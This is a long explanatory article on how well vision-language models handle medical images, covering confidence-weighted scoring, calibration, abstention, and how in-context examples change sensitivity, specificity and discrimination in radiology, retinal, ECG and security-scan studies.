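A study of chest imaging published in *Radiology* in August 2026 also suggests that perception limits accuracy. Accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts supplied written descriptions, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. A good description may already contain much of the diagnosis, so the 76% figure probably overstates how well the models would perform with better perception alone.

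### Rewarding a model for admitting doubt

Ordinary accuracy scoring favors guessing over admitting doubt, because a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does. The second version of Radiology's Last Exam penalizes confident wrong answers, as Suvrankar Datta, who leads the work, explained in an interview with the medical broadcaster ReachMD. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A right answer earns that many points, a wrong answer loses that many, and "I don't know" scores zero.

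In the invented example below, two models are equally accurate on 10 cases but get very different scores.

| Invented example: 10 cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with confidence 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Right with confidence 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong with confidence 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong with confidence 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 3 |
| Accuracy over all 10 cases | 50% | 50% |
| Score (maximum 40) | 0 | 16 |

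Model A's five confident errors cancel out its five correct answers. Model B loses only two points because it gave its two errors low confidence and left three other cases unanswered.

On the real test, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Datta's rule would allow at most 800 points over 200 cases, so the published index must use some further conversion. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would have to be right about 75% of the time to match the radiologists and about 69% to match Claude Fable 5.

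A high score shows that a model can separate its better answers from its worse ones, but it doesn't show that each confidence level is accurate. Under Datta's rule, an answer with confidence c and probability p of being right earns an average of

c × p − c × (1 − p) = c × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5. To maximise its score, a model should therefore report a confidence of 4 for any answer more likely right than wrong, and answer "I don't know" otherwise. It would report the same confidence whether its answer had a 55% or a 99% chance of being right. That difference matters in screening, where a 55% chance of being healthy is not enough to send a patient home.

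The lab also publishes a handover index, which measures how well a model identifies cases it should pass to a radiologist. The index combines the reliability of the answers a model gives on its own, the share of cases it answers and how well it hands over uncertain ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on this index, Claude Fable 5 on the confidence-weighted score and Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy, so the choice of model depends on which of these a hospital needs most.

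Open-weight models and those with medical training did much worse. According to The Decoder, they rarely declined a case and made many errors, most of them stated with great confidence. Allowing models to express doubt is evidently not enough, and Mayer and colleagues found the same when they offered models an "Unsure" option. The lab says that several models would have scored much higher if they had guessed less.

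### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a paper on chest X-ray classifiers, calculates by sorting predictions into 10 bins according to their confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

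Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, and the other two terms are the accuracy and the average confidence within the bin. A value of zero means that confidence and accuracy match in every bin. The paper describes the calibration errors of its trained classifiers, all below 0.10, as reasonable.

A value in that range can hide a serious problem. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Yet the answers people are most likely to trust are wrong 25% of the time, not the 10% implied by the model's confidence.

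Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model can find disease. If 1% of people screened have a condition, a model that gives everyone a 1% probability has a calibration error of zero, but it can't tell sick people from healthy ones. Studies therefore have to report both calibration and discrimination.

Studies differ on how informative the confidence of general models is. It was almost uninformative in the wrist fracture test by Haupt and colleagues, but AuntMinnie reports that high confidence was associated with correct decisions in the *Radiology* study of chest imaging. Confidence can be informative for one model or task and not for another, so a hospital would need to check it for the particular model and finding.

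### Leaving uncertain cases to people

If a model tends to be more confident when it is right, it can abstain from its least certain cases and leave them to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the model still answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering coverage should lower selective risk, but it leaves people with more cases to review.

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes a simple rule for a fine-tuned version of LLaVA-Med that sorts brain scans into four classes. The system withholds its answer if the highest of the four probabilities is below 0.6, or if the entropy is above 1.0. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes:

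H = −Σ p × log p

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all four are equally likely. In an invented example with probabilities of 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0, the entropy is only 0.69 (using natural logarithms), but the system abstains because the top probability is below 0.6. If the probabilities are instead 0.62, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.12, the top probability is high enough, but the system abstains because the entropy of 1.08 is too high.

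Classifiers for chest X-rays can abstain on one finding and still answer for the others. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes a study in *Scientific Reports* that applied this method to DenseNet-121, a conventional network trained on labelled X-rays. The network gives a separate probability for each finding, and a radiologist decides any finding whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

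When the thresholds left 70% of decisions to the network, balanced accuracy on one large X-ray collection rose by 0.07 to 0.09 for all four findings, and balanced error fell by 25% to 36%. The researchers also report gains when they trained the network on one collection and tested it on another. These results show that abstention can work for trained classifiers, but not that a general vision-language model, which may provide only a written confidence figure, can choose equally well which cases to leave to people.

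The remaining 30% of decisions is a large workload, and a low selective risk doesn't guarantee that the automated part is safe. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. The model defers 3,000 people, including 60 with the disease, and clears the other 7,000. Its selective risk is only 40 ÷ 7,000, or about 0.6%, but it has missed 40 of the 100 people with the disease. Even if reviewers judge every deferred case correctly, the programme's sensitivity can't exceed 60%.

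Results from endoscopy show that this is a practical problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a system on images of the digestive tract under a shift in image resolution. When the system answered only the 25% of cases where it was most confident, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%, specificity from 84.5% to 98.5%, and sensitivity from 46.1% to 61.1%. It still missed 39% of the abnormal cases in that group, and experts had to read the other 75% of the images.

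When the researchers instead split the images at random, the system correctly classified all of the 25% it was most confident about. Its confidence was a much better guide without the change in resolution. A clinic with different equipment would need to test the abstention threshold on its own images and count the people with disease whom the system wrongly clears.

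## How do in-context examples act on a model, and does their choice matter?

A clinic with only a few labelled images can put them in the prompt as in-context examples instead of training a model on them. This can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model, the task and the examples chosen. In older models, much of the gain came from copying labels and answer formats. Some larger, newer models make better use of the example images, but the evidence comes from pictures of animals and road signs, not medical images.

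### How a few-shot prompt works

A prompt might contain four chest X-rays, each followed by the question "Is there a nodule?" and the right answer, and then a fifth X-ray with the question but no answer. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) describes the usual layout, which places each image's tokens next to its text. At MedGemma's 256 tokens per image, the five X-rays would use 1,280 tokens.

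The language model connects the new case to the examples through self-attention, a calculation that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get scores, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and averages the values using those weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, write this as

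S = QKᵀ, O = softmax(S)V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, S holds the scores and O is the output. In an invented example, the token just before the answer has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three earlier tokens. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first is the "yes" that follows a similar-looking X-ray, it pushes the model towards answering "yes".

Because the model's own weights stay the same, the user has to supply the examples again for the next patient.

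### What examples can and cannot convey

Examples can give a model several kinds of information:

- The answer format, such as a single word. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, show a correct answer from an older model, OpenFlamingo, that counted as wrong because it had two words instead of one.
- The set of labels. Examples marked "none", "moderate" and "severe" show which grades are available.
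- The decision criterion. Building-site photographs marked SAFE, with a worker far from an excavator, show that the machine's presence alone is not a hazard.
- The appearance of a class. A few scans from an airport's own machine show what a knife looks like on that machine.

In-context examples cannot add detail that the image encoder never captured. When the encoder processes each image separately, its output for the new X-ray is the same with or without examples. If shrinking the X-ray has erased a small nodule, adding labelled examples of nodules will not restore it.

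Examples also do little to help a model with a skill it lacks. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, Princeton, 2026) tested models on counting between 8 and 16 simple shapes in 450 artificial images. Examples raised accuracy for some counts and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15.

### Do models use the example images?

Early work suggested that in-context examples had little effect. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023) found that the images in the examples had minimal influence and the text mattered much more. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) found that models given similar cases as examples did no better than a majority vote over those cases' answers, and that they tended to copy the last example's answer.

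Dos Santos and colleagues blacked out the example images in a photo-captioning task but kept the accompanying text. Most of the seven older models they tested scored about the same as they did with the images visible. But a model can caption a photograph without any examples, so it has little need to use them in this task.

Chen and colleagues built TrueMICL, a set of seven tasks that are impossible without the example images. In one, each example pairs a clock with a number, and the model has to work out that the number is the product of the two the hands point to. They distinguish recognising a familiar task from learning a new one, and open models from 2024 did poorly on the new tasks. Training around 100 extra parameters to adjust the attention given to images improved results by up to 10%, which suggests that the models had been underusing the images.

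In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026), Wang and Li gave models the same puzzle in words and in pictures. The models had to find the odd one out in a group of objects, and only the examples revealed whether shape or colour mattered. The table shows their accuracy.

| Model | Pictures, no examples | Pictures, four examples | Text, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 63.6% | 88.4% |
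| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.6% | 72.9% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.0% | 78.8% | 89.7% |

Picture examples helped every model, but less than text examples did. Wang and Li checked whether the models were using the pictures by forcing each model to spread its attention evenly over the image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell to its level without examples, and two other models lost most of what they had gained from the examples. Gemma 3 27B scored zero, so the intervention probably damaged more than the model's use of the examples.

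The models' attention also suggests where the process fails. In the middle layers, the models linked each example's label to the right object, even when the final answer was wrong. The token that produces the answer attended to the examples only in later layers, where those links had become unreliable. Wang and Li conclude that the models often work out the rule and then fail to apply it to the new case.

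The Princeton study tested whether examples can overcome a learned prior in newer models. Its images included animals with the wrong number of legs and stop signs with the wrong shape. Where possible, the researchers balanced the examples so that each answer appeared equally often. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 percentage points on images that contradicted the prior but only 2.9 on typical ones. If it had learned only the answer format, it should have improved by similar amounts on both kinds of image. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less, and shuffling the labels in their examples made little difference, so these models probably barely used the labels.

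Wang and colleagues also found that examples shifted attention away from image tokens associated with the prior, such as those representing "peacock", and towards those representing the bird's visible legs. Blocking the prior-associated tokens raised Gemma-4 31B's leg-counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8% without any examples. Blocking the same number of random tokens worked less well, so the prior seems to have caused some of the errors.

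This is promising for failures like Zhou's excavator false alarms, where the model encoded the worker's distance but gave it too little weight. However, accuracy on ordinary cases can fall. Qwen3-VL-235B's leg-counting accuracy rose 29.4 points on unusual animals but fell 6.3 points on typical ones. If only 1% of the animals were unusual, its overall accuracy would fall by about 6 points. The other four tasks showed no comparable loss at that model size.

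### Fixed, random and retrieved examples

The simplest choice is to use the same examples for every case, which lets experts check each label carefully. Random selection is riskier when a condition is rare. If 1% of the labelled images are positive, about 96% of random sets of four will contain no positive example.

Retrieval chooses different examples for each case:

1. An image encoder turns every image in a bank of labelled cases into an embedding.
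2. The same encoder embeds the new image.
3. Software compares the embeddings, usually by cosine similarity, and selects the nearest cases.
4. The software inserts those images and their labels into the prompt, often with the most similar case last because models tend to give it more weight.

The nearest cases may be similar in ways that have nothing to do with the disease. A small nodule may change an embedding less than the patient's build or the X-ray machine does. For a patient with a nodule, the model could then get five similar-looking normal X-rays as examples, all labelled "no nodule". A model that copies the majority label would miss the nodule.

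Taking equal numbers of neighbours from each class leaves no majority label among them. *Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models* (Drozdova, Kinakh and colleagues, 2025) tried this on 104 images of two types of radio galaxy. The error rates in the table are approximate, and some are the best from several prompts.

| Information in the prompt | Qwen2-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
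| Written descriptions only | 28% | 14% |
| Five nearest labelled images | 16% | 9% |
| Nearest images, balanced by class | 27% | 11% |

Balancing the classes removed almost all of Qwen's gain but less of Gemini's, which suggests that Qwen had relied heavily on how many neighbours had each label. Qwen must have used more than these counts, because a simple majority vote over the neighbours had an error rate of about 21%. Reordering the examples shifted Qwen's error rate by up to 10 points. Fine-tuning Qwen on 729 labelled galaxies cut its error rate to about 3%, so a clinic with hundreds of labelled images may do better to train on them.

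Huang and colleagues found that retrieving examples worked better than selecting them at random when the examples and the new questions came from the same dataset, but worse when they came from different ones. Retrieval may therefore be a poor choice for clinics that plan to use public images as examples for their own patients.

### A method for choosing medical examples

*MedICL* (Park, Choi and colleagues, November 2026) addresses several of these problems without retraining the main model. Its system first looks for examples with the same type of scan and the same or a nearby body part, then picks from them a varied set that suits the type of question.

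It then checks each candidate example by asking the model that example's question, with the other examples as context. If the model gives too low a probability to the recorded answer, the system discards the example. Finally, it answers the new question with three sets of examples. If the answers disagree about whether there is an abnormality, it adds examples and tries once more.

The researchers used LLaVA-Med 7B, a medical model from 2023, on two sets of radiology questions (VQA-RAD and SLAKE) and one set of pathology questions (PathVQA). Closed questions have fixed answers, such as yes or no, and are scored by accuracy. Open questions need a written answer, which is scored by how much of the reference answer it contains. The second column shows the best zero-shot result for each row.

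| Questions | Best zero-shot | Plain retrieval | MedICL | Fine-tuned LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, open | 29.8 | 33.8 | 43.6 | 61.5 |
| VQA-RAD, closed | 61.4 | not given | 68.3 | 84.2 |
| SLAKE, open | 38.4 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 83.1 |
| SLAKE, closed | 53.9 | not given | 65.9 | 85.3 |
| PathVQA, open | 11.8 | not given | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| PathVQA, closed | 59.7 | 58.1 | 63.7 | 91.2 |

MedICL beat the best zero-shot result by 4 to 14 points. The paper's abstract gives gains of 11 to 14 points on open questions and 7 to 14 on closed ones, but its results for pathology are lower. The zero-shot scores come from the 2023 LLaVA-Med paper, so plain retrieval, which Park and colleagues ran on the same model as MedICL, is a fairer comparison. MedICL beat plain retrieval by 6 to 10 points.

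The checking step seems useful when labels are unreliable. After the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels in the bank, plain retrieval's score on open VQA-RAD questions fell from 33.8 to 28.1, slightly below the best score without examples. MedICL's score fell only from 43.6 to 42.4. But the check could also discard correct examples that contradict the model's prior, which may be the ones that would help it most.

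MedICL took 3.6 seconds per question, compared with 2.0 without examples, and used about six times as many tokens. Park and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity, which matters more for screening. They estimate that the second attempt recovers roughly 40% of the cases where the model failed to mention an abnormality. They tested only LLaVA-Med, so it is also unclear how much a current model would gain.

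In *Synergizing Discriminative Exemplars and Self-Refined Experience for MLLM-based In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine examples chosen to distinguish between classes with a summary of experience that the model refines itself. On 12 sets of medical images, they report results comparable to those of fully trained vision models.

### What happened when doctors chose the examples

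Poor examples could explain why few-shot prompting often disappoints in medicine. *SMMILE* (Rieff, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests models with good examples instead. Eleven medical experts wrote its problems and designed the examples to demonstrate the task. The benchmark has 111 problems from six specialties, with 13 types of image and an average of 3.65 examples per problem.

One problem in Stanford AIMS Lab's *SMMILE* shows a chest X-ray with air and fluid around the left lung. The answer records show that the examples included the same condition on the right side, as well as air alone and fluid alone. The right answer was "Hydropneumothorax, left", so the model had to combine a diagnosis from the examples with the side visible in the new image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B instead repeated one of the example labels, "Pleural effusion, right".

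Rieff and colleagues tested 15 models with and without the examples. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each written answer matched the reference answer, and clinical experts rated the answers separately. The table shows the percentage judged correct for some of the models.

| Model | Automatic judge: without → with examples | Experts: without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6 → 49.9 | 33.3 → 43.2 |
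| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2 → 36.2 | 39.2 → 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.9 → 42.6 | 26.1 → 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 25.3 → 41.8 | 21.6 → 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 31.8 → 40.7 | 36.9 → 33.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 27.7 → 36.9 | 27.0 → 32.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 11.4 → 23.7 | 13.5 → 33.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 21.7 → 10.2 | 22.5 → 10.8 |

The paper reports that examples raised the automatic judge's scores by an average of 8 percentage points, although the scores it lists for the 15 models give an average gain of 6.7. The experts' ratings give an average gain of only 4.2. The experts were stricter than the judge on the two large Qwen models, and they rated Llama-3.2-Vision worse with examples, whereas the judge rated it better. Rieff and colleagues suggest that the judge may have accepted answers that imitated the wording of the examples without being clinically adequate. However, the judge was stricter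 than the experts on LLaVA-NeXT and Claude when the models were given examples.

Even with examples, seven of the 15 models scored below 27.9%, the score for picking an example's answer at random. With only 111 problems, some of them were too close to that baseline for the difference to mean much, but there was no evidence that any of the seven could do better than random copying.

On multiple-choice questions, adding examples lowered accuracy for 11 models and raised it for only three. Claude's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 42.0%. The answer options came from the examples' answers, so a model could see the possible labels even without the examples. These results suggest that much of the benefit on open questions came from learning which answers were possible and how to phrase them.

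Technical errors may explain some of Claude's low scores. The AIMS Lab's records include error messages from Claude about images that exceeded a 5-megabyte limit. The messages refer to images several turns into the conversation, which suggests that the errors occurred in the prompts with examples. The experts' ratings put Claude slightly ahead of GPT-4o with examples, which is another reason to treat its automatic scores with caution.

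### Irrelevant examples and the order of examples

Rieff and colleagues also added one irrelevant example to each problem and retested nine models. When the example came from the same medical specialty as the problem, the average score fell from 24.9% to 22.6%, a relative drop of 9.5%. A random example had almost the same effect. The drop is small in absolute terms, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose, but it shows that matching the specialty is not enough to make an example helpful.

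Order had a much larger effect. In the 69 problems where at least one example had the same answer as the new case, putting such an example last raised scores by up to 71 percentage points compared with putting it earlier. Putting it first lowered them by up to 47 points. A clinic couldn't get this gain by reordering its examples, because it would need to know the right answer to choose which one goes last. A model that always copied the last answer would show the same pattern. In screening, such a model might flag too many people if the last example was positive and miss too many if it was negative.

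More examples did not reliably help either. In a closer look at five models, two examples improved performance, but with more than two, scores varied and often fell below the zero-shot level.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published repeat of SMMILE on the leading models of late 2026. The AIMS Lab's records from July 2026 still list only the original models. Newer benchmarks provide indirect evidence. *Beyond Single View* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on medical tasks with several images, including in-context learning. Open models got worse as the number of images grew, while closed models handled the increase better. *Medical thinking with multiple images* reports accuracies of 54.9% to 57.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on a separate set of diagnostic cases averaging almost seven images each. Those cases did not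 include labelled examples, but the results suggest that leading models in early 2026 still had difficulty combining information from several medical images.

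## How much do in-context examples improve screening, and what do they leave unfixed?

A few labelled examples can make a model's answers more useful for screening. But in published tests, they often changed how readily a model classified people as having a disease without making it much better at distinguishing those who had the disease from those who didn't. A clinic that looks only at sensitivity, or only at accuracy, could easily mistake that change for a better ability to distinguish the two groups.

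### Moving the threshold or improving discrimination

Suppose a model gives scores of 0.45 and 0.30 to two X-rays with a nodule, and 0.35 and 0.10 to two without. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags none of them. Now suppose that examples in the prompt add 0.25 to every score. The model then flags both X-rays with a nodule (0.70 and 0.55) and one without (0.60). Sensitivity rises from zero to 100%, specificity falls from 100% to 50%, and Youden's J rises from zero to 0.5. But the AUROC stays at 0.75, because the order of the scores has not changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 without any examples would have flagged the same three X-rays.

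In the formula from Zhou's excavator study, S = b + Δr + ε, such examples change only the offset b. To improve discrimination, they would have to increase Δ, the score's response to the hazard or disease, relative to ε, the unrelated variation.

Youden's J is zero whether a model flags everyone or no one, so moving an extreme threshold towards the middle usually raises it. A rise in AUROC, or a rise in sensitivity with no fall in specificity, is stronger evidence of better discrimination.

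### Five examples in diabetic eye screening

*Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) measured four models' answers and, for three of the models, the scores behind those answers. The study used Messidor-2, a public collection of retinal photographs from 874 patients with diabetes. Three retina specialists had graded the photographs, and 190 patients (21.7%) had more than mild diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A patient counted as positive if the model flagged either eye.

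In February 2025, the team gave each model three prompts. The minimal one was an instruction to answer true or false in a structured format, the second added the criteria for grading the disease, and the third put five labelled photographs before the one the model had to judge. The table shows sensitivity and specificity, with J in brackets.

| Model | Minimal prompt | With grading criteria | With five examples | AUROC, minimal → examples |
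|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 / 0.91 (0.45) | 0.57 / 0.87 (0.44) | 0.63 / 0.75 (0.38) | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 / 0.99 (0.09) | 0.09 / 0.99 (0.08) | 0.25 / 0.91 (0.16) | 0.66 → 0.63 |
| Grok 2 | 0.24 / 0.94 (0.18) | 0.22 / 0.94 (0.16) | 0.33 / 0.94 (0.27) | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.45 / 0.84 (0.29) | 0.62 / 0.70 (0.32) | 0.56 / 0.74 (0.30) | not available |

With in-context examples, GPT-4o found about 17 more of the 190 patients with disease, but it also wrongly flagged about 110 more of the 684 patients without disease. The share of flagged patients who had disease fell from 62% to 41%.

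A lower threshold would have found as many patients as the in-context examples did, with fewer false positives. Hunt and colleagues report a second operating point for the minimal prompt, with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.59. If a clinic applied that threshold to a random 28% of patients and the default one to the rest, sensitivity would be 0.63, the same as with examples, but specificity would be 0.82 instead of 0.75. No clinic would choose thresholds at random, but this is a minimal baseline, and adding examples did worse.

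GPT-4o-mini's results are easier to misread, because with examples its J nearly doubled while its AUROC fell. With the minimal prompt, the model flagged only about 3% of patients, so almost any lower threshold would have helped. At a threshold that gave a sensitivity of 0.86, its J with the minimal prompt was 0.15, almost the same as the 0.16 it reached with examples.

Grok is the exception, with a nine-percentage-point gain in sensitivity, no loss of specificity and a slightly higher AUROC. At a sensitivity of 0.86, however, its specificity improved only from 0.23 to 0.25, so it would still have flagged three-quarters of the healthy patients. AUROC differences of 0.03 are small for a test with 190 positive patients. The safest conclusion is that five examples left all three models' discrimination roughly unchanged, well below the 0.94 that Hunt and colleagues estimate for retina specialists.

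The examples mainly fixed the format of Gemini's answers. The share that a program could read rose from 85% with the minimal prompt to 100%, while Gemini's J barely changed. A service can't use answers its software can't read, so this improvement matters in practice, but the readable answers didn't become more reliable. The other three models had no such problem with any prompt. They also had less to learn from examples than the models in SMMILE did, because the minimal prompt already listed the two possible answers.

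Changing the prompt also changed which patients a model missed. Hunt and colleagues found that the overlap between the groups missed under different prompts was 0.35 for GPT-4o and 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would mean the same patients every time. The patients GPT-4o missed tended to have milder disease, such as a few small haemorrhages, which screening is meant to catch early.

All four models were old by the end of 2026, and both the photographs and several sets of labels for them are public. Hunt and colleagues therefore describe their accuracy figures as possible upper bounds.

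### One example of an explosive

Accuracy was an even poorer measure of an example's effect in a security test. Poggi, Agnihotri and Keuper (2025), in *Smart Eyes for Silent Threats*, used terahertz imaging, which works through many non-metallic materials without ionising radiation. Their 1,400 images all show the same scene, a small ball of C4 explosive in a metal shell beside a metal plate, each scanned at a different frequency. The C4 is visible at only some frequencies, and a person labelled each image by whether it could be seen.

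The researchers asked two open models whether each image showed C4, first with written instructions only and then with one example, a small crop labelled "YES C4". The published scores imply that 236 of the images were positive, so we can calculate specificity and J.

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1, no example | 49.5% | 92.8% | 40.7% | 0.34 |
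| Mistral Small 3.1, one example | 71.9% | 58.5% | 74.7% | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no example | 72.1% | 50.0% | 76.5% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one example | 53.3% | 96.6% | 44.5% | 0.41 |

Judged by J, the example seems to have helped Qwen but not Mistral, whereas Poggi and colleagues conclude that it improved Mistral and had a mixed effect on Qwen. Mistral's accuracy rose by 22 points only because it answered yes to 433 images instead of 909, and most images were negative. Its J stayed the same, and it missed 98 images of the explosive instead of 17. Qwen's accuracy fell by 19 points, but its J rose, either because it discriminated better or because its threshold moved to a better place. We can't tell which without scores. Answering no to every image would have been right 83% of the time, more often than either model.

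The same positive example made Mistral less likely to output "yes" and Qwen more likely to. A user therefore can't assume that showing a model an example of a threat will make it more likely to flag threats.

The test provides little evidence about performance in real security checks. Every image contains the explosive, so a "negative" is an image where the C4 isn't visible, not an image of a harmless bag. The person who labelled the images also considered early model predictions. The prompt included each image's number and an instruction to concentrate on the middle of the frequency range, where the C4 is clearest, so a model could have beaten chance without using the image.

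### Heart tracings

The largest improvement in any of these tests was in reading heart tracings, or ECGs. Engelstein, Ramon-Gonen and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of the GPT-4o Model in Interpreting Electrocardiogram Images for Cardiac Diagnostics*, asked GPT-4o whether ECGs from an Israeli hospital were normal or abnormal. They started with 30 of each and did not test the model on any they used as examples.

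| Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Detailed written guidance | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Six examples | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Six examples and guidance | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Ten examples and guidance | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

When given only the question, GPT-4o called nearly every ECG abnormal. Its specificity was 0.07, so its Youden's J could not exceed 0.07, even if its hidden scores ranked the ECGs well. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better threshold. Adding guidance to the six examples looks more like a gain in discrimination, since specificity rose and sensitivity did not fall, but only four more of the 27 normal ECGs were classified correctly.

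In practice, the answers went from useless to informative, even if only the threshold had moved. They also became less safe in one respect, because the best prompt missed 30% of abnormal ECGs while the bare prompt missed none. An emergency department might accept that miss rate when deciding whose ECG a cardiologist should read first, but it could not accept it if patients with "normal" results would skip the cardiologist.

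Examples helped GPT-4o much less with naming the abnormality. There were six categories, so guessing would score about 17%. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 28%, with or without written guidance. With six examples, one from each category, it scored 31%, and adding guidance raised this to 41%. The increase from 28% to 31% is probably an artefact, because the percentages correspond to 17 ECGs named correctly out of 60 and then 17 out of 54.

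Even the 41% comes mostly from the easier categories. GPT-4o recognised eight of nine normal ECGs and five of nine from patients with pacemakers, but only nine of the other 36, which included the ECGs of patients having a heart attack.

Engelstein and colleagues report a confidence interval of 81.8% to 84.6% for their best accuracy on the normal-or-abnormal task. This narrow interval reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same 50 ECGs. For a new group of patients, sampling error alone would widen it to roughly 70% to 92%. They also combined all the examples into one or two images, which may have made details harder to see.

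### Newer models need examples less

Two studies of the same retinal photographs show how much the value of in-context examples depends on the model's age. Both used IDRiD, a collection of 516 photographs from an eye clinic in India. Diabetic retinopathy appears in 67.4% of them, so a model that always answered "retinopathy" would reach that accuracy.

Ayhan, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in *In-Context Learning for Data-Efficient Diabetic Retinopathy Detection via Multimodal Foundation Models*. Its accuracy was 64.1% with a basic prompt and no examples, and 75.4% with a longer prompt describing the signs of disease. Adding the ten most similar photographs from each class as examples raised accuracy to 84.1% and cut the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.129. RETFound, a specialised retinal model that the team fine-tuned on the same collection, was only slightly more accurate,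 at 84.9%, but it was better calibrated, with an error of 0.081.

The system chose its twenty examples from a bank of about 464 labelled photographs, the same ones available for training and tuning RETFound, and it used RETFound's own embeddings to find the most similar. With 20 random examples per class, Gemini was significantly less accurate than RETFound. A clinic copying the best result would therefore need hundreds of labelled images, not just twenty, and a specialised retinal model.

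Retrieving similar examples also failed in one case that matters for detecting early disease. A photograph with retinopathy looked mostly healthy, so the most similar examples also looked healthy, even those labelled as diseased. Gemini called the photograph normal, but it answered correctly when given random examples, which showed more obvious disease. Ayhan and colleagues suggest combining similar and random examples.

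Newer models can reach similar accuracy with simpler prompting. *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, given a simple prompt and no examples, was right 88.5% of the time. That was better than Gemini 1.5 Pro with its long prompt and 20 chosen examples. GPT-5.2 scored 77.9%, so not every newer model beat Gemini 1.5 Pro.

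Nouyed and colleagues then added five random examples to each prompt and repeated the test on photographs from a second collection, DeepDRiD. The table shows sensitivity and specificity as percentages.

| Model | IDRiD, no examples | IDRiD, five examples | DeepDRiD, no examples | DeepDRiD, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4 / 99.6 | 73.7 / 97.8 | 45.6 / 93.1 | 55.4 / 93.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.8 / 96.4 | 80.0 / 95.6 | 73.2 / 74.9 | 73.9 / 78.6 |
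| Pixtral-Large | 58.0 / 97.0 | 74.2 / 86.1 | 43.3 / 78.6 | 60.7 / 68.7 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 92.6 / 79.2 | 91.2 / 79.0 | 80.5 / 82.7 | 66.7 / 91.7 |

With examples, GPT-5.2's sensitivity on DeepDRiD rose by almost ten points while its specificity stayed the same. This is the best evidence here that examples can improve discrimination in a fairly recent model, although GPT-5.2 still missed 45% of the diseased eyes. Gemini 3 Flash got worse on both measures on IDRiD, which a shift in its decision threshold cannot explain. The examples may have interfered with its classification of new images. On DeepDRiD, MedGemma flagged disease much less often and lost more sensitivity than it gained in specificity.

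Pixtral, an open model from 2024, gained the most accuracy on IDRiD, 7.4 points. That gain depends on how common disease is in the collection, because the in-context examples also raised the model's false-alarm rate from 3.0% to 13.9%. If only 10% of the photographs showed disease, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would lower its accuracy from about 93% to 85%.

Random selection may have made the results less consistent, since about one in seven purely random sets of five would contain no normal eye for comparison.

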